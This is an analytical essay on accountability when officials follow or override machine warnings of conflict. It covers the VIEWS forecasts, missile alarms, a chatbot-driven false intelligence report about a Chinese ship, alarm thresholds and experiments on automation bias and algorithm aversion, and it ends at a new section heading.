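# Accountability When Decision Makers Ignore or Follow Machine Warnings of Conflict

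## Machine warnings of conflict and the people who answer for the response

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw computer readouts that showed missiles coming from the United States and dismissed them as a false alarm, as BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* recounts. In the spring of 2026 US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified nuclear weapons parts in the ship's cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

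A machine warning is a statement, produced entirely or mostly by a computer system, that conflict or attack is likely or already under way. Someone has to receive the warning, judge it, and then act or not. If the result is bad, a parliament, a court or an inquiry may want to know who that person was and why they responded as they did. The subject therefore draws on conflict forecasting, military warning, the psychology of taking advice, and the theory of public accountability.

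A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen, and a miss is an event that happens without a warning. Decision makers override a warning when they decide against what the machine's output indicates, and they defer when they accept that output in place of their own judgment.

### Forecasts, sensor alarms and written assessments

Machine warnings of conflict differ most in how much time they give governments to respond. Statistical forecasts of violence give them months or years. One prominent source of these forecasts is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a joint project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University in Sweden. Every month, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the system predicts how many people will die in conflicts that involve a state, from 1 to 36 months ahead. *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*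 (Sweijs and Teer, 2022) describes the model behind it, which looked for patterns in conflict history, population, economy, political institutions and protest, and covered both whole countries and small squares on the map.

Sweijs and Teer list the readers of these forecasts: the Swedish foreign ministry, the European Union's diplomatic service, the United Nations, aid organisations and academics. The EU and the West African bloc ECOWAS also run their own systems. The EU uses its system to list places at risk up to four years ahead, and explicitly says it does not aim to predict conflict. ECOWAS tracks 94 indicators and uses only open sources, out of respect for its members' sovereignty.

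People who receive these warnings can, in principle, respond in many ways, with no fixed deadline for any of them. Rohwerder (2015), in *Conflict early warning and early response*, found preventive measures in fields including diplomacy, the military, farming, schooling and journalism. The UN's commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) has its own version of the VIEWS model, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the numbers as a complement to the qualitative assessments that UN staff already make. When the projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month, Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, told PRIO that the forecast should be a "clear warning bell" for anyone working on the country. Such a warning goes to many offices at once, and none of them is required to act on it.

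Natural disasters make a useful comparison. Sweijs and Teer describe a pilot scheme in Bangladesh in which the UN's humanitarian office released an agreed sum of money once flood forecasts crossed a preset level and analysts had verified the result. They note that warning of floods carries fewer risks than warning of violence, because it has no political dimension and the aid, such as storage drums, is fairly straightforward. Warning of violence can mean accusing a government of preparing a massacre.

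A sensor alarm leaves only minutes to respond. The United States uses infrared satellites to detect missile launches. On the night of 7 January 2020, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at American and allied forces in Iraq. The alert went to the 2nd Space Warning Squadron in Colorado, whose crew had six minutes before impact, according to Asia Times. People at a base in Iraq then heard a loudspeaker warning to seek shelter.

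An alarm like this goes to the warning crew, the commanders and troops under the flight path, the air defence units that might shoot the missiles down and, if the attack is large enough, the national leadership. Their options are few and rehearsed: take cover, intercept, report upward or, in the nuclear case, retaliate. Waters recounts in *Space Warfighter Heritage* that early detection of hundreds of Iranian missiles and drones in April 2024 let US, Israeli and other allied forces track and intercept them. U.S. Space Force's *Seconds matter* describes a barrage against Israel in which a person still handled the data before leaders decided, despite the speed of the process. An operator analysed the missile warning data and passed it to senior leaders, whose decisions affected more than 560,000 troops.

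A newer kind of warning comes from intelligence assessments that analysts write with the help of a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. In 2024, Marines aboard three ships in the Pacific used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to possible local threats, according to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. A superior officer reads such an assessment first, followed by anyone else who receives the report. These readers usually have hours or days, and unlike a base commander with missiles overhead, they can ask where the finding came from and send someone to check.

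The form of a warning also affects whether people know that a machine was involved. A forecast appears as a number and a sensor alarm as a track on a screen, and the people who handle them know that a machine made them. A written assessment looks like any other report, so its reader may not know that a machine helped produce it. Such a reader cannot knowingly defer to the machine or override it.

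### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Two questions sort most of the cases. Was the warning right? And did the person who received it follow it or override it?

| | The recipient follows it | The recipient overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning is right** | Troops in Iraq take shelter from Iranian missiles, January 2020 | An officer in Hawaii tells radar operators not to worry about approaching aircraft, Pearl Harbor, December 1941 |
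| **The warning is wrong** | US forces prepare to board a Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Petrov dismisses the missiles on his computers, September 1983 |

Real cases fit these cells only roughly. The radar of 1941 was not a computer, and its operators had to interpret the echo themselves. Officials found the error about the Chinese ship and called off the boarding, as The Straits Times reported in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No one died in the January 2020 attack, though 110 people later needed treatment for brain injuries, according to Defense News' *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021). But the satellites were not the only reason for this success. Snow (2020), in *American Troops Had Only Hours to React to Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack*, reported that the troops had some hours to prepare, and commanders had already evacuated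 part of the force. Nobody can say exactly how many more people the six-minute alarm saved.

Following a warning is also different from deferring to it. A commander who checks a report, finds it sound and acts on it has followed it while still using their own judgment. A minister who never opened a forecast has not overridden it, although the result may be the same for the people affected by the conflict. Investigators would want to know which of these happened.

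When the machine fails to warn of a conflict, the case falls outside the grid because there is no warning to follow or override. People can still defer to the machine in such cases, as when a watch officer relaxes because the screen is empty instead of judging the situation independently.

It is harder to judge whether a forecast of violence was right than whether a sensor alarm was. Missiles are either already in the air or not, and the answer comes within minutes. A ship's cargo can also be checked. But a forecast of violence is about something that has not happened yet, and the people who read it may change whether it happens. If governments had read the Sudan forecast and pressed the parties into a truce that prevented the deaths, the record would show a false alarm.

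Forecasts also produce false alarms. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares predictions with events along the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 small map squares, but only 7 squares had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 were false alarms. The paper promotes a competing model, which marked 8 squares, so the example may not be typical. Still, a forecast can be roughly right about a region and wrong about most of the places it marks. Whether an official considers that a good warning will depend on whether the official is planning a regional aid budget or deciding which villages to evacuate.

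### What it means to be accountable

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. In 2007 the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, tried to define it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Later work such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps much the same three elements.

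On this definition, the actor can be an official or an organisation. A forecasting model is neither, and nobody can oblige it to justify itself or penalise it for a bad answer, so the account has to come from a person or body that built, used or bought it.

Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of accountability by the forum to which someone answers: political (parliament, voters, the press), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and inspectors), professional (peers) and social (interest groups and the public). Each forum requires different information and applies its own standard, which he calls the problem of many eyes. Petrov breached his instructions but was right, so a forum judging obedience and one judging results could reach opposite verdicts on him.

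The actor must explain their conduct, which after a warning could mean the decision itself, the checks that came before it, or the choice months earlier to rely on that system. The consequences range from criminal penalties and dismissal to the loss of a reputation on television. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose any. A research group that publishes its forecasts and error rates is transparent, which Bovens treats as helpful to accountability but not enough for it. Someone must also be able to call the group in, question it and impose consequences based on its answers.

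Accountability in this sense concerns past decisions, but Bovens points out that it also affects future ones, because officials anticipate the judgment and adjust what they do. For example, an officer who receives a warning is already thinking, to some degree, about a later inquiry.

### Who might answer, and why blame is hard to assign

Five parties could usually be held accountable for the response to a machine warning. The model builder chose the data, decided what counts as an event and tested the model's accuracy. The analyst read the output, may or may not have checked it, and put it into words. The commander acted on it or held back. The minister answers to parliament for all three, often without having met them. The institution bought the system, trained the staff and wrote the rules for its use.

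Each party has a defence that shifts responsibility to others. The builder can reply that a forecast is only a probability and that others chose how to use it. The analyst can say that they passed on what the system produced, the commander that they relied on a report in the proper format, and the minister that they relied on the commander. The institution can say that it had a procedure and that someone should have followed it.

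Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and the false report about the Chinese ship is a small example. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) traces the report to intelligence that originated with one command. It then passed through an analyst at another command, a chatbot, and a second use of AI to put it in standard form, before reaching the armed personnel who prepared to board. A monthly conflict forecast passes through even more people, starting with those who count conflict deaths.

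Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can hold the organisation liable as a whole, which spares it the work of finding individuals. The law limits this option. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government. The forum can also start at the top and let the minister take all the blame. It can hold every member responsible for everything, which Bovens thinks suits only small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what he or she contributed. Bovens finds this last approach the fairest, but it also requires the most evidence. When a machine is involved, the forum would need to know what the screen showed, what the analyst changed and what the commander could see, and it can learn these things only if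 someone kept a record.

Even a warning system with a perfect record can give only the probability of an attack. Suppose a system gives each of ten bases a 10 percent chance of attack next week, and its figures are accurate, so that about one in ten such warnings is followed by an attack. Five commanders evacuate and five stay, and one of the bases that stayed occupied is attacked. To the public, one commander ignored a warning and lost people, five panicked over nothing, and four kept their nerve. Yet all ten received the same estimate, and the commander who lost people made the same decision as the other four who stayed.

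A forum that judges conduct by its outcome will punish that commander and praise the other four. To judge the decision itself, it would have to ask what is lost by evacuating, how many people would die if missiles hit a full base, and whether anyone had told the commanders in advance how likely an attack had to be before they should evacuate.

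## How a forecast becomes an alarm, and who chooses the threshold

VIEWS publishes numbers, and a number becomes an alarm only when someone decides that it is high enough to act on. That level is the alarm threshold, which the ten base commanders needed. Researchers make part of the choice long before any official sees a forecast, when they decide which deaths to count and which errors to penalise.

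### From news reports to a forecast

VIEWS starts with a list of violent events that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) compiles, mostly from news reports. Each event has a date, a place and a number of deaths. The model covers only fighting over government or territory in which at least one side is a government, according to VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. It therefore excludes massacres of villagers by a militia and wars between two militias.

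Even within that definition, people can disagree about what happened. The monthly forecasts use UCDP's provisional data, but the team scores them against the final yearly data, which leave out any conflict with fewer than 25 battle deaths in the calendar year. A clash that kills ten people can therefore appear in the provisional data but not in the final data. Both datasets also miss some deaths because, as *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) points out, coverage depends on what news outlets find worth reporting and whether information reaches reporters. Some apparent false alarms may have correctly predicted killings that nobody reported.

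The team then adds predictors. For the previous version of the model, Hegre (2023) listed past violence, protests, terrain, natural resources, cities, borders and drought. Each of many sub-models pairs one group of predictors with one learning algorithm, and an ensemble combines their outputs with different weights. For the country forecasts, Hegre's team searched for the weights that gave the smallest mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual figures.

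Besides forecasting the expected number of deaths, the system gives each place a monthly probability that deaths will reach a threshold. The threshold is 25 deaths in the month for a country and one for a map square about 55 kilometres across. A country with 24 deaths in a month therefore counts as having no conflict.

VIEWS's *Model Directory* dates the current version, fatalities003, to November 2025. The project's funders include the British foreign ministry and the UN refugee agency. In April 2026 VIEWS described work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on turning forecasts into triggers for early action, especially for insurance that pays out automatically. A contract would then set the threshold, and no minister would have to approve the payment at the time.

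PRIO reports that the system correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. That is a fairly easy test, because most large wars last more than a year and a list copied from the year before would probably get several right too. Death tolls are harder to predict. The model projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, after UCDP recorded 59,600 there in 2025, and PRIO notes that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

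A single expected figure also hides the worst case. PRIO gives the example of a place where the average forecast is 10 deaths next month but there is a small chance of 1,000. In 2023 it invited researchers to forecast the probability of each possible outcome, and teams from 13 institutions took part. In February 2025 a benchmark model called Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and map squares. Models by Mittermaier and colleagues were among its closest challengers on map squares. These models had beaten benchmarks built from conflict history in nearly all of the team's tests on 2018 to 2023, so forecasting future months was evidently harder.

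Simple models do well because violence tends to continue where it already exists. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) forecast deaths one month ahead in about 50 countries with frequent violence. A model that used only past deaths had an average error of 0.572 on a logarithmic scale. Adding national income, type of government, population and ethnic composition barely lowered the error, to 0.571. A model that used only those added factors had an error of 0.742.

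This is bad for prevention because a country at peace has no recent deaths to learn from, and Chadefaux and Schincariol accept that their result may not hold for first outbreaks. Mueller (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, treats the start of conflict in previously peaceful places as a key problem for using forecasts to prevent wars. The usual way of training models makes the problem worse. A prediction of no deaths in a quiet place is almost always right, so, as *The geometry of conflict* explains, predicting an outbreak does little to reduce the error that a general model is trained to minimize.

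Researchers can train a forecasting model to give more weight to rare events. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) presents a model whose training score weights errors in months with deaths four times as heavily as errors in quiet months. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes another, which processes monthly maps of deaths as a stack of images and uses scoring rules that favour rare events. These adjustments have a technical purpose, since quiet months would otherwise dominate the training, but whoever chooses the weight of four has also begun to decide how much worse it is to miss a war than to predict one that never comes.

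### Why a good model can give mostly false alarms

The base rate is how often an event occurs among all the cases watched, and for conflict it is very low. Mittermaier and colleagues studied 13,110 map squares in Africa and the Middle East. In an average month, fewer than 0.4 percent of the squares, or about 50, had any deaths from fighting that involved a state.

This imbalance affects two common scores very differently. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case of conflict above a randomly chosen case of peace, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision is based on a list of all cases, ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk. At each real conflict on the list, it takes the share of cases up to that point that were real conflicts, then averages those shares. Random guessing scores about the base rate on this measure, as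 Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) point out in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*.

von der Maase (2025), in *The Currents of Conflict*, reports both scores for a model that used only past violence to forecast conflict in African map squares over 36 months, from 2015 to 2017. The AUC was 0.93 and the average precision 0.27. The best early version of VIEWS, on the same test, had 0.95 and 0.28.

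The same forecasts produced an AUC of 0.93, which sounds excellent, and an average precision of 0.27, which sounds poor. An AUC of 0.93 means that, on average, 7 percent of the peaceful squares rank above a square with conflict. On a map with 13,000 peaceful squares, that is about 900 squares. Most conflicts will rank much higher than this average suggests, and a few will rank far down the list, but even a small share of 13,000 easily outnumbers 50 real cases. Peaceful squares ranked above conflicts reduce the average precision but barely affect the AUC. An average precision of 0.27 is still far better than guessing, and nearly 70 times better if the base rate in the African data was also about 0.4 percent.

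Neither score involves a threshold, but von der Maase needed one to map the model's hits and errors, and chose 0.06 because at that level the model predicted roughly as many conflict squares as the last month of the training data contained. A square could therefore count as a predicted conflict even if the model gave it only a 6 percent chance of conflict.

The map's forecasts looked accurate for the first three months of 2015. In April, fighting spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan, and the map missed more of the violence. In north-eastern Nigeria, the army had driven back the armed group Boko Haram, so some of the map's warnings there were false alarms. Violence later returned to the area. Von der Maase argues that the risk had been real all along, and that misses are a more pressing problem than false alarms for anyone using such a system.

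In an invented example, a system watches 200 countries at peace, and war breaks out in 4 of them each year. The system warns of 80 percent of these wars and wrongly flags 10 percent of the countries that stay at peace. That makes 3.2 correct alarms a year (80 percent of 4) and 19.6 false ones (10 percent of 196). Only 14 percent of these roughly 23 alarms are correct.

The system gives an official a lot of information about where to look, even though most of the countries it flags will stay at peace. A country picked at random has a 2 percent chance of war. That chance is 14 percent if the system has raised an alarm and less than half a percent if it hasn't. An official who looks only at the false alarms might miss this difference and conclude that the system is useless.

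The same system can produce very different records depending on where someone sets the threshold. These figures are invented too:

| Alarm threshold | Wars with a warning, per year | Wars missed, per year | False alarms, per year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 34% |
| Middle | 3.2 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 14% |
| Low | 3.8 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 6% |

The model is equally good in every row. Mittermaier and Gottwick describe the trade-off between catching every conflict and avoiding false alarms, and they advise deciding which mistakes are tolerable. Readers cannot decide that from the table alone, because it omits the harm a missed war does, the cost of a response, and how many false alarms people will accept before they stop listening.

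### When an alarm is worth acting on

A simple rule brings the costs in. Let p be the probability of war, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avert if war is really coming. A government that acts pays C whatever happens. A government that waits pays nothing if peace holds, but with probability p it suffers the loss L that it could have averted. Its average loss from waiting is therefore p × L. Acting makes sense when

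p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the threshold. If acting is cheap compared with the harm it averts, a small probability is enough.

L is only the damage that the action would avert, which is usually much less than the war's total damage. Suppose a war would do 2 billion dollars of harm. An envoy with a 1 percent chance of stopping it would avert 20 million dollars of harm on average. If the mission costs 1 million, C / L is 5 percent. A troop deployment with a 25 percent chance of stopping the war would avert 500 million on average. If it costs 100 million, C / L is 20 percent.

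If an alarm is right 14 percent of the time, sending the envoy costs 1 million and averts 2.8 million on average, so it is worth doing even though there will probably be no war. Deploying the troops costs 100 million and averts an average of 70 million, so it is not justified. It would be justified at the high threshold in the table, where 34 percent of alarms are right and the deployment would avert about 170 million. A foreign ministry and a defence ministry that use the same model for the same country should therefore have different thresholds, which they can apply only if the system publishes its probabilities instead of a single alarm.

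The foreign ministry should look at the probability of war in each country, or at least in the countries that a lower threshold would add, because the average accuracy of all alarms can mislead. At the low threshold, 6 percent of alarms are right, which is above the 5 percent needed to justify sending an envoy. But moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 40 alarms and catches only 0.6 of a war. The extra missions would cost 40 million dollars and avert 12 million dollars in losses.

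The rule needs an accurate p, and it assumes that acting does no harm of its own and that all wars are equally large. An evacuation plan that would be wasteful in a conflict with 10 deaths may be essential in one with 1,000, so the official needs the range of outcomes as well as the average. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* that decision makers need a calibrated sense of what could plausibly happen, because wrong predictions have severe consequences. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

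Someone has to choose a threshold even if current forecasts are too crude for a formula like this. Mittermaier and Gottwick think forecasts are best used as risk assessments, alongside qualitative analysis, and that seems right. An analyst who knows the country may revise the model's 14 percent to 8 or to 30, but someone still has to decide whether the new figure is high enough to raise an alarm.

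People often choose the threshold without announcing it. ESCWA sorts countries on its risk site into high, medium and low risk, so someone had to choose the cutoffs. Von der Maase's threshold of 0.06 would suit an action that averts about 17 times what it costs, provided the model's probabilities are accurate, but the number came from matching counts on a map, not from considering any action. Governments have their own thresholds. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response*, national decision makers and donors typically want more data and certainty before they act. Under the cost-loss rule, waiting for near certainty makes sense only when acting costs almost as much as the harm it would avert, which can be true of a war but is hardly ever true of a diplomatic visit.

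The model builder can defend the estimate of p but has no special authority over the cost of acting (C) or the loss (L). Those depend on how much a government should spend to protect people in another country, and whether it counts their deaths the same as those of its own soldiers. The cost of acting falls mostly on the government that acts, while most of the loss falls on people who cannot vote it out. A minister who counts only losses at home will therefore set a small L and a very high threshold. A leader may also have private reasons to fear a false alarm more than a missed conflict, or the reverse.

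Setting the threshold is a policy choice, and the person or office that makes it should have to answer for it. Accountability is easiest if a minister or agency writes down the threshold before the alarm comes, along with the costs and losses used to set it. A parliament could then ask whether the threshold was reasonable and, separately, whether officials kept to it. If nobody wrote anything down, an official can later pick a threshold that justifies whatever they did.

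### Warnings that change the outcome

The discussion so far assumes that a government's response to a forecast does not change the probability of war. That would be a fair assumption about weather, which *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) uses as its example of a prediction whose users do not affect the outcome. Its contrasting example is a company whose managers see a poor sales forecast, cut prices and sell more than predicted. Predictions that influence the outcome they predict are called performative, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) counts both self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as examples.

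A warning of war is meant to help prevent the war, but preventing it makes the system's record misleading, as with the imagined truce in Sudan. Suppose the envoys in the invented system with 23 alarms a year did far better than anyone assumed and stopped three out of every four wars it predicted. Of the 3.2 wars with a warning, 2.4 would never start. Only 0.8 of the 23 alarms would then be recorded as correct, or 3.5 percent, compared with 14 percent without the envoys. The system would also appear to have caught only half of the year's wars, since 0.8 would break out after a warning and 0.8 without one.

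A careful official who compares that 3.5 percent with the envoy's 5 percent threshold will conclude that the missions are a waste of money and cancel them, even though the figure is low because the missions worked.

The error can also get into the model. The VIEWS team retrains its models each year when UCDP releases new data. If governments had prevented several wars, the new data would include cases where danger signs were followed by peace, and the retrained model would give lower probabilities the next time those signs appeared. The developers could correct for this only if they knew where governments had stepped in, and much diplomacy is secret.

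The leader's record suffers in the same way, because the budget shows the cost of the envoy but nothing records the war that did not happen. A leader who ignored the same warning and got lucky, with no war following, looks wiser and has spent less. But a leader who overreacted to a false alarm can also use this problem as an excuse, by claiming that the response prevented a war.

These cases are very hard to tell apart afterwards. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. If the market gives an outcome an 85 percent chance and it fails to happen, the market may have been wrong, or the forecast may have affected the result by making the favourite's supporters complacent and alarming their opponents. The forecast may also have been accurate, because outcomes with an 85 percent chance fail to happen 15 percent of the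 time even when nobody reacts to the forecast. One case cannot show which explanation is right.

Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that a forecast becomes part of the conflict once governments and aid agencies use it. Rebels may move to avoid detection. Aid agencies may concentrate on a predicted hotspot and draw resentment there. A state may use more force to prevent predicted unrest, which could cause the violence that the model forecast. The alarm would then look correct, and the official who ordered the crackdown could cite the violence as proof that the crackdown was needed.

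Chadefaux and Schincariol think that models built only on past violence are less vulnerable, because deaths are harder to hide or fake than economic and political indicators and because such forecasts suggest fewer specific interventions. But an official who learns only that violence will probably continue has little idea what to do about it. Armed groups or governments may also still stage attacks or suppress reports of them if they believe that violence triggers intervention.

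This part of their paper is an argument that they do not test on forecasts governments used. The effect is probably small now because governments rarely act on these warnings. It would grow if governments acted on them more often, or if insurance contracts began to pay out on forecasts.

Officials can reduce this problem by recording each forecast, decision and action at the time. With enough cases, a reviewer could compare alarms that led to action with alarms that gave a similar probability of conflict but did not lead to action. Even this comparison would be rough, because governments tend to act where the danger already looks worst. Wars might therefore be more common after governments act than after they do nothing, even if every action reduced the risk.

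## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice: what the studies measured

A full record of alarms, decisions and actions would also show how often officials trust a machine too much or too little, but no such record appears to have been published for any conflict warning system. The evidence comes from experiments, some with soldiers, and from child protection offices and criminal courts, where officials have worked with computed risk scores for years.

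Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, as US forces nearly did with the Chinese ship. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert came, like the watch officer who relaxes because the screen is empty. Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the alternative, which is usually the person's own judgment.

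Relying heavily on a machine is not a bias if the machine is reliable enough to justify it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they could, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Likewise, an officer who rejects a false alarm for good reasons is not averse to algorithms. To tell bias from good judgment, an inquiry would need to establish how accurate the machine usually was and what the person knew about its accuracy.

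### Why people trust a machine too much or too little

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort, so people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of gathering and weighing information themselves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) add in *What is Human in Judgment?* that people who hand over part of a task also pay less attention to both the system and the situation it is supposed to track.

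A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and her co-authors, found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked an aid 200 times and found it right every time has little reason to check it again. People may therefore miss the rare failures of a very reliable warning system.

People often become averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, especially if it repeats the mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) review this research in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and also attribute aversion to a lack of control over the algorithm and a lack of insight into how it works. They report that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, while having to answer for a decision reduces it.

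Their review also notes that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, in a cockpit or a hospital, where there is a fact to discover, and aversion in predictions of sales, exam results or crime, where even the best model is often wrong. Applying this pattern to conflict is a guess, but if it holds there, crews will tend to trust sensor alarms too much and officials will tend to dismiss forecasts of violence. The pattern also has exceptions. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's.

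### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn report the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy.

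Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

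Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched answers, and they compared this with an index of each person's knowledge and use of AI. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

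Some people who switched dropped a wrong answer for a right one, so only part of the reliance on AI shown in the curve was automation bias. A smaller analysis separates good switches from bad ones. Among people who had done poorly during practice, about half of the switches by those with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Experience with AI seems to have helped them judge when to follow its advice.

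People were only 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch when the survey described the AI as well tested. This description mattered more to people who already trusted AI, while those with below-average trust mostly relied on their general opinion of the technology. If officials behave the same way, a certificate of testing will do little to persuade a minister who distrusts forecasting models.

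The participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would give 2.5. People who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice from almost anyone. A trained radar operator has less reason to do so, and the next step was therefore to repeat the experiment with people who had military training.

### West Point cadets and civilians

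Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer, and only those where the advice came from the AI.

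| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting right advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first two rows both measure how often people followed wrong advice. The rates in the first row are a share of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The rates in the second row are a share of only the trials in which the AI was wrong, which roughly doubles them, and are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The second row is more useful because it shows how often people went along with the AI when it was wrong. On either measure, cadets did so less than half as often as civilians.

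The third row is much less certain. According to the paper, these figures cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the paper's count of 516 is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, which gives roughly 520 easy rounds with advice.

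If so, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer was counted as rejecting right advice. About half of the 516 trials, or 258, would have had right advice, and the paper records 229 of them as rejections. In most of those 229 trials the cadet had probably been right from the start, since it is hard to believe that cadets turned down nine out of ten correct recommendations.

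Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that cadets were as averse as civilians. Neither conclusion is reliable if the table's rejection figures include cases of agreement. Real rejections were also sometimes reasonable. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, though without a time limit, while the AI's advice was right only about half the time. A cadet who always ignored the advice might have done better than one who always followed it.

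The cadets paid more attention than civilians to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it did not, while the civilians' rates were almost identical (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but in the experiment the label had no connection with accuracy. Real officers also have to rely on a supplier or a testing office for such assurances, so the cadets' habit will help them only if those assurances are true.

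It isn't clear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. They knew more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis neither AI background nor practice scores detectably affected who followed wrong advice. The reason may be military training or the kind of student West Point admits. Timing may also matter, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The paper makes the debatable argument that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little in between.

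Cadets are also very different from the people who decide on war. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A head of government is decades older and usually hears about a warning from someone who has already interpreted it. The experiment also could test only errors of commission. In rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so nobody could fail to act because an alert was missing.

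### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, came closer to real military decisions. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of an AI system that helps choose military targets. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, according to the abstract that Schneier on Security reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Features that explained the AI's output reduced the aversion, which was greatest when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

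This is important evidence against the common fear that soldiers will approve every recommendation they see on the screen. Still, some of the reluctance may have been sensible. Under the cost-loss rule, the more harm an action would do, the more certain a person should be before taking it. A soldier who accepts a recommendation to bomb an empty warehouse but questions advice of the same quality about an apartment block may simply require more certainty for the more harmful strike.

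Targeting also differs from warning. A soldier who hesitates over an attack proposed by a targeting aid can usually wait, but waiting after an alarm reports incoming missiles is itself risky.

Language models raise another problem, because their advice comes as fluent prose. The aircraft experiments used a one-line recommendation, which participants could compare with the picture in front of them. An intelligence summary written by a language model also gives reasons, which may be invented. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent and persuasive language may make automation bias worse. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that these models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Both warnings are plausible, but neither paper estimates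 how often an analyst or officer would be misled.

Aversion also gives no protection to an officer who does not know that a chatbot helped write the report.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

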